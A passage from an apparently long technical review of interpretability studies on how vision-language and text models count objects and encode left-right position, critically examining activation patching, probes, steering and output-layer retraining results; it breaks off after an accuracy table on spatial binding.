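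3. Run the second input, but overwrite the placeholder's activations with the saved ones.
4. Record the probability the model gives to each number.

If the model now answers "3", the activations at the third square contain information that the model can use as a count of three. Hasani and colleagues apply the same procedure to lists of words such as "apple, apple, apple". Their main results for text come from Qwen2.5-7B, which has no vision encoder, and those for images come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so comparing the text and image results also means comparing two models.

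To measure the effect of a patch, they use a causal influence score:

influence = ½ × [(rise in the probability of the predicted answer) + (fall in the probability of the original answer)]

If a patch raises the probability of the predicted answer from 0.02 to 0.50 and lowers that of the original answer from 0.90 to 0.30, the score is ½ × (0.48 + 0.60) = 0.54. A score of 1 means all the probability moved from the original answer to the predicted one. A patch that lowers the probability of the original answer without raising that of the predicted one can still score up to 0.5, so the score is best read alongside the probability of the predicted answer.

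Hasani and colleagues first tested whether the count is stored in the context (the image or list) or in the question that follows it. Swapping the context between two inputs with different numbers of items gave an influence score of 0.61 for text and 0.57 for images, compared with 0.02 and 0.03 for swapping the question. Zeroing the context lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.73 for text and 0.65 for images, while zeroing the question lowered it by at most 0.05.

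The part of this result about the image was nearly guaranteed, because a model cannot count objects in a picture it no longer has. The part about the question is more useful. It agrees with Che and colleagues' finding that patching the instruction has almost no effect, even though the two groups used different pictures and measures.

Hasani and colleagues tested for a tally more directly by putting each item through CountScope separately to see whether the first item gave "1", the second "2" and so on. In lists that repeat one word, the probability of the item's own number was 1.00 for each of the first five items and still 0.84 for the ninth. In images, the probabilities for the five objects were 0.51, 0.63, 0.71, 0.34 and 0.76, and the fourth object was more likely to give "5" than "4".

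Lists of different words gave intermediate results. The first three items gave the right number every time, but the probability of the right number fell to 0.26 by the sixth item and 0.07 by the seventh. The near-perfect tally is therefore specific to repeated words, at least in this model.

Objects in an image have an order because the decoder receives the image tokens row by row. In photographs, too, the numbers from CountScope tended to rise from left to right and top to bottom. The supplement to *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* reports an average probability of 0.38 for an object's own number and 0.15 for other numbers. For the fourth object in a photograph, CountScope usually gave "3" instead of "4".

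These results show that an object's token carries information about its place in the sequence, but not that the model uses this information to count. A token near the bottom right could give a higher number merely because objects there tend to come late in the order. To test whether the model keeps a running count, Hasani and colleagues had to change the number encoded in one object's token and see whether the later objects' numbers continued from the new value.

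### Making the model continue another count

Hasani and colleagues, for example, copy the activations of the last two items in a seven-item source over those of the first two items in a five-item target.

The target still contains five items, so a model that adds them all up in one step should answer 5. A model that keeps a tally would have a count of 7 at the second item, add one for each of the three remaining items, and answer 10. In general, a model that keeps a tally should answer with the source's count plus the target's count minus the number of patched items, here 7 + 5 − 2 = 10.

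The table gives the results for prompts that describe the counting task before the items. For images, the description was in the system message. Scores were similar or somewhat lower when it was in the user's prompt instead.

| Items patched | Influence score, text | Influence score, images | Probability of predicted answer, text | Probability of predicted answer, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
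| 2 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

With two items patched, the text model almost always continues the source's count. In the VLM, the answer predicted by the tally is only slightly more likely than the original answer, with average probabilities of 0.48 and 0.40. With one item patched, the original answer is still more likely, at 0.46 compared with 0.32 for the predicted answer.

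The text score of 0.23 for one item shows why the probabilities matter, because the predicted answer never appeared and the whole score came from a drop in the original answer's probability. The averages for three items have a different flaw. They seem to include pairs in which the last three items are copied from a three-item source, which should leave the answer unchanged. The text model's average probabilities for the predicted and original answers add up to 1.28, which is possible only if the two answers are sometimes the same. The corresponding average for images may also be somewhat too high.

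Even so, the result for images is hard to explain without some form of continuation, because a model that simply summed evidence from five objects would have little reason to answer 10. The result may be weak partly because the model counts poorly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on only 42% to 44% of pictures that repeated a single shape in this setting, whereas Qwen2.5-7B was right on 92% of the lists that repeated a single word.

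In a list, the model can also use the commas to count, a shortcut that images lack. Hasani and colleagues found that the commas encode the count even more clearly than the words do, with each comma after the first encoding the number of the item that follows. When they replaced every comma's activations with those of the first comma, the probability of the right answer fell by an average of 0.75 for repeated words and 0.97 for mixed words. Since the strong count in text is partly stored at the commas, it would be wrong to assume that the VLM counts five squares on a plain background the same way.

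*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models (2026)* gives separate support for a tally in text, without images. It tested six open models. In those that responded to the intervention, count information built up across the item positions, the model read it at mid-depth, and it reached the final token only after that.

The image result could also be explained another way. The vision encoder connects distant parts of the picture before the decoder starts, so the seventh object's token could hold "7" because it is the seventh object or because the picture contains seven objects. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it always copies the last objects of the source, and the final object's position equals the total. Copying the third and fourth objects of a seven-object picture into a five-object target would distinguish them. The answer should be 4 + 3 = 7 if the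 tokens hold each object's place in the order, and 10 again if they hold the total.

### Which number becomes the answer?

If each item holds a number, the model still needs a way to get its answer from one of them. Hasani and colleagues replaced only the target's last item with the source's last item, and the result did not fit the obvious explanation that the model uses the number at the last item.

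Suppose the target has three items and the source has seven. The target's last item then holds "7", and the model tends to answer 7. If the target has seven items and the source has three, the last item holds "3", but the model tends to answer 6, the largest number still present. When two items are replaced, the predicted answer is the larger of the source's count and the target's count minus two.

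With the task in the system message, this largest-count effect was strong in images. The influence scores for one and two patched items were 0.76 and 0.87 when the source was smaller, and 0.82 and 0.89 when it was larger. For text, they were 0.25 and 0.49 when the source was smaller, and 0.54 and 0.80 when it was larger. The text scores may be lower because the commas can keep the old count when the last item changes.

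The cases where the source picture has fewer objects are weaker evidence than their scores suggest. A model that sums over objects would also answer 6 if patching the seventh object made the model stop recognising it as an object. Summing does not so easily explain an answer of 7 when the source picture has more objects, although a token that holds that picture's total could produce this answer.

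Choosing the largest number cannot fully explain the answer either. Hasani and colleagues report that the tally restarts under some conditions. In a list with two apples, three oranges and four peaches, the last orange gives "3" and the last peach "4". In another experiment, they divided pictures of 10 to 20 objects into four rows by drawing lines across them. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 50.4%, compared with 15.3% when the model reasoned in words about the undivided pictures. They suggest that the model counts each row separately. If so, four rows of 4 would give a largest number of 4 when the right answer is 16, so the model would also need to add the rows together, at least in these pictures.

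### Why larger numbers appear later

Hasani and colleagues next transferred activations only up to a chosen layer and let the model compute the remaining layers. For an input with nine items, the numbers one to nine became readable in order, from about layer 5 to about layer 16, in both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

A tally would produce this pattern. An attention head can read only what earlier layers have written. If the model has to read "4" from the fourth item before it can store "5" at the fifth, an earlier layer must have written the "4", and the same holds for each item before it. Each extra item then needs roughly one more layer, which is about consistent with eleven or twelve layers for nine numbers. Hasani and colleagues conclude that a model's depth limits how far it can count.

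But larger numbers might appear in later layers even if the model keeps no tally, because they are harder to tell apart and the model needs more layers to separate them. Hasani and colleagues found that the vectors for larger counts lie closer together, and Che and colleagues found that pictures of one to four dots form separate clusters while those with more dots overlap. The published comparison also scales each number's readability to its own maximum, so a number that never becomes very readable can look as distinct as one that does.

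*Why MLLMs Struggle to Count (2026)* shows how crowding among larger numbers can arise without any tally. Suppose one attention head looks at M image tokens, of which n contain an object, and gives each object token r times the weight of a background token. The share of its attention that falls on objects is

A(n) = nr / [M + n(r − 1)]

As this share grows, the head's output moves from "all background" towards "all objects", and later layers could turn its position between the two into a number. With 144 tokens and r = 20, going from one object to two raises the share from 0.12 to 0.22, but going from nine to ten raises it only from 0.57 to 0.60. The head adds up all the objects in one step, but each extra object changes the output less because the head's weights must sum to one. If r = 1, the steps are equal, but each is only 1/144. The formula assumes that every object sits in its own token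 and that all object tokens are identical, so it describes what a single head could do, not what Qwen2.5-VL-7B has learned.

### Counts stored in the background

The finding about the empty parts of the picture fits a tally least well. Hasani and colleagues transferred either object patches or background patches into CountScope and measured the probability of the correct total. The table gives the averages for pictures with one to five objects.

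| Image size | Object patches | Background patches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patches | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 6 × 6 patches | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 10 × 10 patches | 0.42 | 0.61 |

In the smallest pictures, object patches give slightly better readings than background patches. In larger pictures, the background gives clearly better readings, sometimes by a wide margin. With five objects in a 10 × 10 picture, for example, the probabilities were 0.30 for objects and 0.49 for background. Hasani and colleagues attribute the difference to object patches becoming more informative when little background remains.

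The number of patches may also matter. A 10 × 10 picture with three objects has 97 background patches and three object patches, and the paper reports no comparison with equal numbers of each. If the background patches went into CountScope together, there were more of them to carry the signal.

A tally could leave the final total in the background, because empty patches after the last object can attend to it and copy its number. The decoder's causal mask prevents empty patches before the first object from getting the total this way. If those patches also gave the right total, it must have come from the vision encoder. Hasani and colleagues combine all background patches, so their figures cannot separate the two cases. Repeating the measurement on only the patches before the first object would test this directly.

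The available evidence suggests that at least part of the count signal comes from the vision encoder. When Hasani and colleagues patched four layers at a time, the background gave stronger signals in the early decoder layers, and the objects became more informative in deeper layers. *NumerosityVLM (2026)* tested seven VLMs on 10,800 synthetic pictures that varied the number, size and arrangement of objects independently. Linear probes could separate the numbers early in the vision encoder, so the decoder does not have to build the count from nothing, although this does not show whether the models use the early signal.

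The high-scoring heads are also consistent with this. In Che and colleagues' images, each dot lies in the centre of one of 144 regions, each the size of an image token. A head that spread its attention evenly over a five-dot image would put about 3.5% of it on the dots' tokens. Several of the strongest routing heads put 10% to 25% of their image attention on object regions, so they favour the dots, but most of that attention goes elsewhere. Some of it may collect count information from the background, although attention heads also often give weight to tokens they take little information from.

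### Can both accounts be right?

The broad timing is similar in both accounts. In Hasani and colleagues' experiments, the numbers one to nine become readable by about layer 16. In Che and colleagues', the count starts to leave the image tokens at about layer 15 and has its strongest effect at the last prompt token at layer 23. The image tokens could prepare a count, routing heads could move it, and the heads in layer 26 could turn it into the right word. Che and colleagues say counting requires the model to "maintain a running tally", though they do not test for one.

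Under this combined account, if a count of two is ready several layers before a count of nine, the handover should come earlier for pictures with fewer dots. Neither group has reported testing this. Che and colleagues could do so by plotting their patching results separately for each number instead of averaging over all 100 pairs.

One of Hasani and colleagues' results is harder to reconcile with the handover. They averaged the activations at each place in the order and subtracted one average from another, for example the third from the sixth. Adding this difference to the third item should make it act like the sixth. They added it only in layers 21 to 26, by which point, according to Che and colleagues, the image tokens have lost much of their influence. Even so, the influence scores for images were between 0.25 and 0.62, depending on the size of the shift. Adding a vector at six layers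 may be a much stronger intervention than patching a normal activation at one layer, so the two results could both be correct. If so, the image tokens can still change the answer after layer 21 but normally have little effect there.

The routing heads' attention could also help distinguish a tally from a one-step sum. In a tally, the final total sits at one object, so a head at the last prompt token needs to attend only to that object, whereas a head that adds up the evidence in one step should attend to all of them. Che and colleagues report how much attention falls on the objects as a group but not how it divides between the first and the last. Hasani and colleagues found that the last object, usually at the lower right, most often gave the total, but nearby objects gave it too, and the signal weakened in pictures with more than five objects.

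Both groups also made the problem easier by fitting each object to a patch or token. Che and colleagues put one dot in each token's region, and Hasani and colleagues matched the size of their shapes to the model's patches. On such pictures, counting objects is nearly the same as counting non-blank tokens. *ResVision (2026)* reports that counting failed when this match broke down. With ten adjacent tokens, a model counted at least 93% of the pictures correctly when there were fewer objects than tokens, but none when there were more. This suggests that the token is the unit of counting. It doesn't show how the model combines the units, because a tally that moves from token to token and a sum over tokens would both fail in this way.

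On present evidence, a strict tally that starts at zero and adds one at each item describes well how Qwen2.5-7B counts a list of repeated words. Qwen2.5-VL-7B more likely uses a mixture, in which the encoder supplies an early estimate of the number of objects across the picture, the decoder adds some information about order, and the model uses both at the last prompt token. The continued-counting result is the main reason to include a tally in that mixture.

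### The dispute over CountScope

Che and colleagues object that the earlier work, CountScope, relies heavily on probing, which they say is unreliable on synthetic pictures because these are so simple. They also write that CountScope does not explain what individual heads and layers do.

The first objection is only partly fair. CountScope patches an activation into another input and records the model's answer. It trains no classifier, so it can't learn to count pixels as a probe can. Simple pictures are still a problem for it, because an object's number, its position and the total are easily confused. But Che and colleagues run their own patching experiments on black dots, which are at least as simple.

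The second objection is correct, and Hasani and colleagues acknowledge that "a complete circuit discovery is still missing". It also applies to *Counting Circuits*, which goes further by naming heads but does not show that those heads are sufficient for counting.

Hasani and colleagues have not replied in print. They revised their paper in April 2026, a month after *Counting Circuits* appeared, and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR that June, but it does not cite Che and colleagues' work. The tests on photographs in the supplement partly address the complaint about simple pictures, though the tally signal is weaker in photographs than in drawn pictures.

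## Why do models give a wrong count when the right one can be read from their activations?

A VLM may answer "6" for a picture of seven dots while a probe trained on its activations gives 7. Three research groups have concluded from results like this that the model has the right count internally but fails to express it. If they are right, a better vision encoder would do little to improve counting, and developers should work on the step that turns a quantity into a word. However, a probe can also give the right number when the model hasn't counted the objects.

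### A model that can't count past 49

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a tiny VLM from scratch, so they knew which numbers it had seen. Its vision encoder and decoder have two layers each, with two attention heads per layer. The images are 19 by 19 Go boards, and the model has to count the black stones and ignore the white ones. There can be up to 30 more or fewer white stones than black ones, so the model can't work out the answer from how much of the board is covered. Each stone fills one patch, and the board gives 361 image tokens.

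The decoder first learned to count up to 99 characters in strings of text. The whole model then learned to count stones on boards with 49 or fewer, while training on text continued. By the end, it could count 75 characters and write "75", but its training had never included a board of 75 stones labelled with the count.

The model was always right on boards with up to 49 stones, but its accuracy dropped to 0% from 50 stones onwards. It still counted text perfectly up to 99 but failed from 100, so it had not learned a general rule for text either.

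To find out whether the encoder still registered the stones, Pang and colleagues trained a linear probe to decide, for one image token at a time, whether it contained a black stone. The probe learned only from boards with up to 49 stones. They then ran it on all 361 tokens and added up its answers:

hidden number = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z₃₆₁)

Here zᵢ is the encoder's output for token i, and f is 1 if the probe detects a black stone and 0 if it doesn't. The hidden number matched the true number on boards with up to 120 stones.

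The probe shows that the encoder's output distinguishes black stones from white stones and empty points, however crowded the board is. The total can be worked out from that output, as it could from a sheet of 361 ticks and crosses, but the researchers do the adding. The probe doesn't show that the model holds the total anywhere, so the term "hidden number" is misleading.

Another experiment tested whether the model uses what the probe detects, by blocking attention to the tokens for up to five stones. If each stone adds one to the count, blocking three on a board with 40 stones should change the answer to 37. The answer fell by exactly the number blocked almost every time for up to three stones, and slightly less often for four. For five, the paper reports a rate of 77.2% in one place and 73.25% in another.

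So in this small model, each stone's contribution sits at its own token. Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems to work differently, since Hasani and colleagues could read totals from its activations for the background of pictures. The blocking test also covers only boards with up to 49 stones, all of which the small model counts correctly, so we can't tell from it what happens to the stones' contributions on boards the model miscounts.

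### Comparing quantities it can't name

A comparison task gives better evidence that the model forms some kind of total. Pang and colleagues trained the model to answer whether a board has as many stones as a list has characters, using boards with up to 49 stones. On boards with 50 to 99 stones, its accuracy was above 70%, against 50% for guessing, although it could not output any of these numbers in the counting task. Accuracy started to decline partway through this range and was at chance from 100 stones upward.

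To do this, the model has to combine evidence from many stones into something it can compare with the text. If the unequal pairs differ by 20 or more, a rough estimate is enough to reject them. If the list has 361 characters, as in the counting task, the model may not need a number at all, because it could compare the proportion of black stones with the proportion of target characters. The separate training may also have created a representation that the model doesn't use when it counts.

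The evidence that the decoder keeps the exact total is weaker than it first appears. Pang and colleagues trained probes on each decoder layer and got 100% accuracy on boards with 50 to 99 stones, which they take to mean that the total is still present in the last layer. But they describe these probes as an extension of the stone-by-stone method. If the probes again make one decision per image token, the result shows only that the decoder's image positions still differ by whether they hold a black stone. This is expected, because each position keeps its own running vector through the layers.

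### What the errors look like

For counts above 49, the model mostly answers 49 or a small number such as 5 or 6, or gives no answer. Pang and colleagues explain this with a "fractured magnitude hypothesis". They argue that the model has learned separate representations of quantity for images and text, with no link between them for numbers it has never seen paired.

Another possible explanation for the 5s and 6s is that the model writes numbers one digit at a time. During training on boards, an answer that began with a digit from 5 to 9 always ended there, because the two-digit answers stopped at 49. The model might therefore write the correct first digit and stop, answering 5 for 57 stones or 6 for 63. If so, the model retains more information about the count in some of these errors than its 0% accuracy suggests. Sorting the errors by the true number of stones would test this.

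Pang and colleagues also removed attention heads one after another to find which ones the model needs for each task. In 73.58% of cases, the heads needed for stones and those needed for text did not overlap. The paper presents this as evidence of separate circuits, but the decoder has only four heads. If each task needed just one head, chosen at random, the two heads would differ 75% of the time.

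They then tested a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on 6 by 6 boards with up to 20 black stones, and let it reason in words before answering. Its accuracy on images fell quickly beyond five stones and was close to zero by 15, while its accuracy on text stayed above 50%. The summed probe was off by less than 0.1 on average. Probe accuracy stayed above 99% through the first 40 decoder layers and declined slightly towards the end.

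The two models fail in a similar way, but perhaps for different reasons. The small model had no examples of boards with more than 49 stones, but Qwen3-VL-32B has almost certainly seen many captioned pictures of eight or fifteen objects. Its wrong counts were widely scattered for images but often off by exactly one for text. A model that adds up objects imprecisely would also produce scattered errors, even if it linked quantities to number words correctly. Qwen3-VL-32B was the only pretrained model Pang and colleagues tested, because the other open models they tried counted poorly even below ten, and they note that their conclusions strictly apply only to it.

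### A count at the last prompt token

In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) placed their probes at the last prompt token, where the count normally arrives from the image tokens. The probe reads the count from a single vector there, without having to add anything up.

They studied InternVL2-1B, InternVL2-4B, Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Each of their four synthetic datasets contains 1,170 pictures of one to nine shapes on a white background. The shapes in a picture have the same or different colours, and the same or different forms. The fifth dataset is CountBench, a set of real photographs. At every layer, they trained separate probes to predict the true count, the model's answer, and whether that answer was wrong.

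The true-count probes, except for the simplest design, which fits a single straight line, scored above 80% on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. InternVL2-1B itself gave the right count for only 24% to 30% of the synthetic pictures. The true-count probes also peaked at earlier layers than the probes for the model's answer, which did best near the end. These results are much better evidence for an internal total than a sum over stones is.

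El-Shangiti and colleagues next asked whether the true count and the model's answer lie along the same directions in the activation. Each probe has a matrix of weights, and its most important directions span a small subspace. They compare the subspaces of the two probes as follows:

alignment = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) / k

Each ρ measures how closely a direction in one subspace matches its best counterpart in the other, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. Alignment was close to zero for the two nonlinear designs and higher, but still limited, for the linear ones. The paper concludes that the model encodes the right count in a part of the activation that is only weakly connected to its answer.

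Low alignment between the probes for the true count and the stated count is hard to interpret without a baseline. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two small subspaces are nearly perpendicular unless something makes them line up, and many different directions can predict the same label. Two probes trained on the same labels from different random starting points might also score low. On one dataset, Qwen3-VL-8B's stated count matched the true count for 92% of pictures, so low alignment there could hardly mean that the model holds two competing counts.

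### Steering with the answer in hand

Probes show what can be read, so El-Shangiti and colleagues also tried to change the answer by steering InternVL2-1B at the last prompt token. The true-count probe has a weight vector w for each number. For each picture they calculated a direction from two of these vectors:

direction = (w for the true count − w for the model's answer) / length of that difference

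They scaled the direction to the size of the activation, multiplied it by a strength between 5 and 65, and added the result to the activation. Accuracy rose from about 27% to nearly 46% on pictures with mixed colours and shapes, and by 6 to 8 percentage points on two other datasets. Random directions did not improve accuracy, and lowered it at higher strengths.

The steering formula contains the true count, which limits what the experiment can show. If the picture has seven objects and the model answers 5, the researchers push the activation away from "5" and towards "7". Because they supplied the 7, an answer of 7 shows that this direction can influence the output, but not that the model had already encoded a 7 and failed to use it. Pushing towards "8" might have produced an 8 just as easily. Comparing with random directions doesn't rule this out, since they don't point towards any number.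 A fairer test would steer towards whatever number the probe decodes from the model's own activation, without using the right answer.

The formula is also undefined for pictures the model already counts correctly, because the difference is then zero. Yet strong steering reduced accuracy below its starting point on one dataset, which can only happen if some right answers became wrong. The experiment must therefore have steered the model on some of those pictures too, in a way the formula doesn't describe.

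### Asking the model again

The resulting method does not need the true count when it runs. A detector trained on the activations predicts whether the model's first answer is wrong. If it predicts an error, the model is asked again and shown its first answer with the statement "That's definitely wrong." El-Shangiti and colleagues compared this with asking again about every picture, and with asking again about randomly chosen pictures, as many as the detector had flagged. The table gives accuracy for some of their tests.

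| Model and pictures | First answer | Ask again about all | Ask again about a random selection | Ask again about flagged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B, mixed colours and shapes | 26.5% | 23.5% | 24.0% | 31.8% |
| InternVL2-4B, mixed colours and shapes | 34.6% | 50.9% | 45.7% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, mixed colours and shapes | 71.5% | 71.5% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one colour, mixed shapes | 67.0% | 77.5% | 71.9% | 77.5% |
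| Qwen3-VL-8B, CountBench | 79.9% | 89.0% | 81.1% | 88.6% |

The detector contributed little to the largest gain, 15.6 points for InternVL2-4B, since asking the model again about every picture worked slightly better. The detector mattered more for InternVL2-1B, which got worse when asked again about every picture.

A gain doesn't mean that the model went back to a correct internal count, because changing a wrong answer can only help. InternVL2-1B corrected 8% to 17% of its flagged errors, a range that includes the 12.5% expected from choosing at random among the other eight possible answers. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 25% to 61%, but it may often miss by only one, in which case trying a neighbouring number will often work. On the black dot pictures used by Che and colleagues, its answer was exact 73% of the time and within one of the right number 95% of the time.

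The detectors may be recognising crowded pictures, which the models miscount more often, rather than reading a discrepancy between two counts. El-Shangiti and colleagues warn that detectors trained on the vision encoder probably do this. Detectors trained on the decoder could do the same. Testing a detector separately on pictures with the same number of objects would remove most of this shortcut.

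### Is the output layer to blame?

Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, place the error at the last step, where the model turns its final vector into a score for each word. They tested five VLMs of the standard design on pictures of one to nine shapes on a black 9 by 9 grid. They used 24 kinds of object, such as magenta circles and cyan squares, and listed the possible answers in the question.

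A linear classifier trained on the last token's vector at the final decoder layer identified the count almost perfectly. When LLaVA-OneVision-7B passed the same vector through its own output layer, accuracy was about 30% lower. The other models behaved similarly. In most of them, the classifier also did well on the average of the vision encoder's output. The exception was PaliGemma 2, where the classifier's accuracy was 51% on the encoder's output but reached 99% in the decoder, so the decoder must make the count easier to read.

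They then retrained only the output layer. For the synthetic test, the training and test pictures had different combinations of shape and colour and different object positions. They trained and tested separately on photographs from PixMo-Count, a public counting dataset that they rebalanced.

| Model | Synthetic, before | Synthetic, after | Photographs, before | Photographs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
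| InternVL3-8B | 52.3% | 73.5% | 67.1% | 70.5% |
| LLaVA-Interleave-7B | 45.7% | 66.6% | 46.3% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 67.5% | 81.1% | 46.1% | 49.7% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 74.9% | 89.3% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.7% | 80.1% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

The average gain was 17.13 points on synthetic pictures and 4.46 on photographs. Because the final vectors did not change, they must already have contained information that the original output layer used poorly. This is the most direct evidence in the three studies that some counting errors arise after the model has the relevant information.

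Retraining the output layer could have improved the counts even if the fault lies in an earlier layer. That layer may write the count in a direction that the output layer, which has to handle the model's whole vocabulary in every kind of text, was never trained to read. Some of the improvement could also come from correcting a general preference for certain digits. For instance, when the question listed the possible answers, the models did better on pictures of nine objects than on pictures of six, seven or eight.

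The retrained models also score well below the near-perfect classifier, with LLaVA-OneVision-7B reaching 81%. The classifier may have had an easier test. Alghisi and colleagues used the same layouts for all 24 kinds of object, so a classifier trained on all of them together could have already seen a test picture's layout in another colour. Unless they kept matching layouts out of the training data, the classifier could have partly relied on recognising layouts rather than reading a count. The retraining test avoids this problem, so its lower figures are probably a better guide to how much count information a simple readout can recover from a new picture.

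### Could the probe be doing the counting?

Che and colleagues object to count probes, particularly those of Alghisi and colleagues. Che and colleagues say a probe can be over 99% accurate before the VLM has processed the input. They don't describe an experiment behind that figure, but their reasoning is sound. If every object is the same size on a blank background, the number of coloured pixels gives the count, and a linear probe is good at adding up pixels.

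The objection applies most directly to Pang and colleagues' stone-by-stone probe. The white stones prevent the probe from relying on the covered area, but it only has to distinguish black patches from white or empty ones, which it could do from the raw pixels. Its success on boards with 120 stones is then unsurprising, since each patch looks the same however many others are filled. The objection doesn't apply to the comparison task or the blocking test, because the model itself gives the answer in both.

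This objection weakens the evidence from Alghisi and colleagues' near-perfect classifier, especially because a classifier on the encoder's output already did well in most of their models. It applies less to their retraining result. A retrained output layer is in effect another linear probe, but it worked on positions and combinations of shape and colour that were absent from its training data. It also worked on photographs, where adding up pixels helps little, although the gain was much smaller.

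The probes of El-Shangiti and colleagues are less open to Che and colleagues' objection because they read the last prompt token, which contains no pixels. Attention must have carried any information about the image there, but that information need not be a count. The shapes in their synthetic pictures have a fixed size, so a probe could calculate the number from a vector that records how much of the picture is coloured. El-Shangiti and colleagues argue that the activation must contain the count itself, because simple probes did about as well as a small neural network. That rules out a probe that needs complicated calculations, but Che and colleagues' objection applies to linear probes.

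Even on simple pictures, the count probe of Che and colleagues performed poorly before the middle layers of the decoder, probably because averaging the object tokens hides how many there are. A probe's input therefore affects how much we can infer about the model from the probe's accuracy. Activations from a model with random weights would be a useful control, in addition to raw pixels.

### Six fingers

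For some errors, the activations may not contain the correct count. Yang and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B an image of a hand with six fingers and the text "The number of fingers in the image is". The model answered 5. It scored "6" no higher than unrelated digits such as 1 and 7, so the correct answer was not a close second to 5, the usual number of fingers.

Their attribution graph for this prompt contains a direct path from the image tokens to the output "5" through features associated with five, including one that combines the appearance of a hand with the number five. They found no feature for the number six or for six objects, but they found features for the number two in the upper layers, which they suggest may be active because hands come in pairs. On this account, the model recognises a hand and recalls how many fingers hands have, without counting the ones in the picture.

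Yang and colleagues write in their main text that visual features for "6" were suppressed to the level of other numbers, but in their supplement they write that they could find no such feature. Suppression would mean that the decoder had received some evidence of a sixth finger. They lean towards the explanation that the vision encoder did not supply this evidence, partly because the graph for another image, a simple sum, did contain features for groups of three objects. Fingers are harder to separate than objects with space between them, and Gemma-3-4B compresses the whole image into 256 tokens, so neighbouring fingers may share a token.

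This result comes from one image and one prompt, and failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the model has none. The graph keeps only the most influential features, and its error nodes could hide others. To help show whether any sign of the sixth finger reaches the decoder, one could turn down the hand feature and check whether the score for "6" rises above those for "1" and "7".

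## Where does the model get left and right from?

When a VLM is asked whether a cup is to the left or right of a plate in a photograph, it could get the objects' positions from its vision encoder or its language decoder. The vision encoder gives each patch a position code based on its row and column, so the image tokens it outputs may already record where each object is. The language decoder adds its own position codes and receives the image tokens row by row, so it could also work out left and right. Researchers have tried to separate these two sources by changing one and leaving the other alone.

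### Three squares in a row

Most of the experiments in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Kelly Cui, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, March 2026, revised October 2026) use Qwen2-VL-7B. In a typical picture, a red, a green and a blue square stand in a row, and the model has to name the colour of the square to the left of the green one. It answers almost all of these questions correctly. The model turns the picture into a 12 by 12 grid of image tokens, and each coloured square covers four tokens.

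They trained a linear probe on the tokens that cover the squares to predict whether a token belongs to the left, middle or right square, then applied it to the background tokens. The probe assigned tokens above and below each square to that square, so its predictions formed three vertical strips. When the squares were arranged diagonally, the strips were diagonal too.

The strips seem to come from the way an encoder marks position. Before its first layer, Gemma-3-4B's encoder adds a learned vector to each patch for its position in the grid. At that point, a probe gave background tokens in a square's column the correct label with an average probability of 0.90. Qwen2-VL-7B's encoder instead uses rotary position embedding, which rotates the query and key vectors in each attention head by angles that depend on row and column, so the attention between two patches depends on how far apart they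 are. In this encoder, the probe started at chance, and the strips formed over the first five to ten layers.

Other work links spatial information to position codes. *Geometry without Position?* (2026), an analysis of 14 vision transformers, concludes that the spatial structure in their tokens depends mainly on these codes rather than on visual content alone. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that position codes also account for the position signals on object words inside the decoder.

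The encoder's tokens record both a square's place in the picture and its place in the row. Kelly Cui and colleagues separated the two by shifting the row, so that the same spot held the rightmost square in one layout and the leftmost in the other. A probe trained on both layouts labelled the square correctly in each, which it could not have done from place in the picture alone. A probe trained on only one layout usually failed on the other, so it must have relied partly on place in the picture.

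### Swapping squares and swapping strips

Kelly Cui and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on this signal by patching in activations from a second picture, in which the red and blue squares were swapped. They replaced the activations for the red square on the left of the first picture with those for the red square on the right of the second, and did the reverse for the blue square. The colours stay in place, but the tokens on the left now contain the encoder's output for an object on the right. If the model relies on that information, its answer should change from "red" to "blue".

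Swapping whole strips of tokens, covering both the squares and the background, changed the answer to "blue". This held at the decoder's input and at every decoder layer up to 24, by which point the last prompt token had received the information needed for the answer. Swapping only the tokens covering the squares did not reliably change the answer at any layer.

The swap doesn't change the decoder's own position codes or the order of the tokens. The red square's tokens still come before the blue square's in each row, so a decoder that relied on its own codes would still have answered "red". The result is good evidence that the decoder relies on the encoder's signal when it conflicts with the decoder's own codes.

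This result is weaker evidence that the background in particular matters. The two squares cover 8 of the 144 tokens, whereas two full-height strips, each four tokens wide, cover 96, so swapping the squares alone leaves most of the image inconsistent with them. The result also doesn't show that the squares' tokens lack a position signal, since the probe learned to read position from those tokens. Swapping only the background would show how much it contributes by itself.

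### A second source in the decoder

Kelly Cui and colleagues then tried to remove the encoder's position signal altogether. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour, alone in the middle of a picture, and replaced the background tokens with tokens from an empty picture. They repeated this with pictures of coloured shapes and of objects such as apples and bells. The table gives the models' accuracy. Guessing among the three items would give 33%.

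| Model | Squares, before | Squares, after | Shapes, before | Shapes, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% | 43% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% | 62% | 100% | 51% | 96% | 19% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% | 57% | 99% | 64% | 99% | 54% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% | 41% | 55% | 78% | 63% | 42% |

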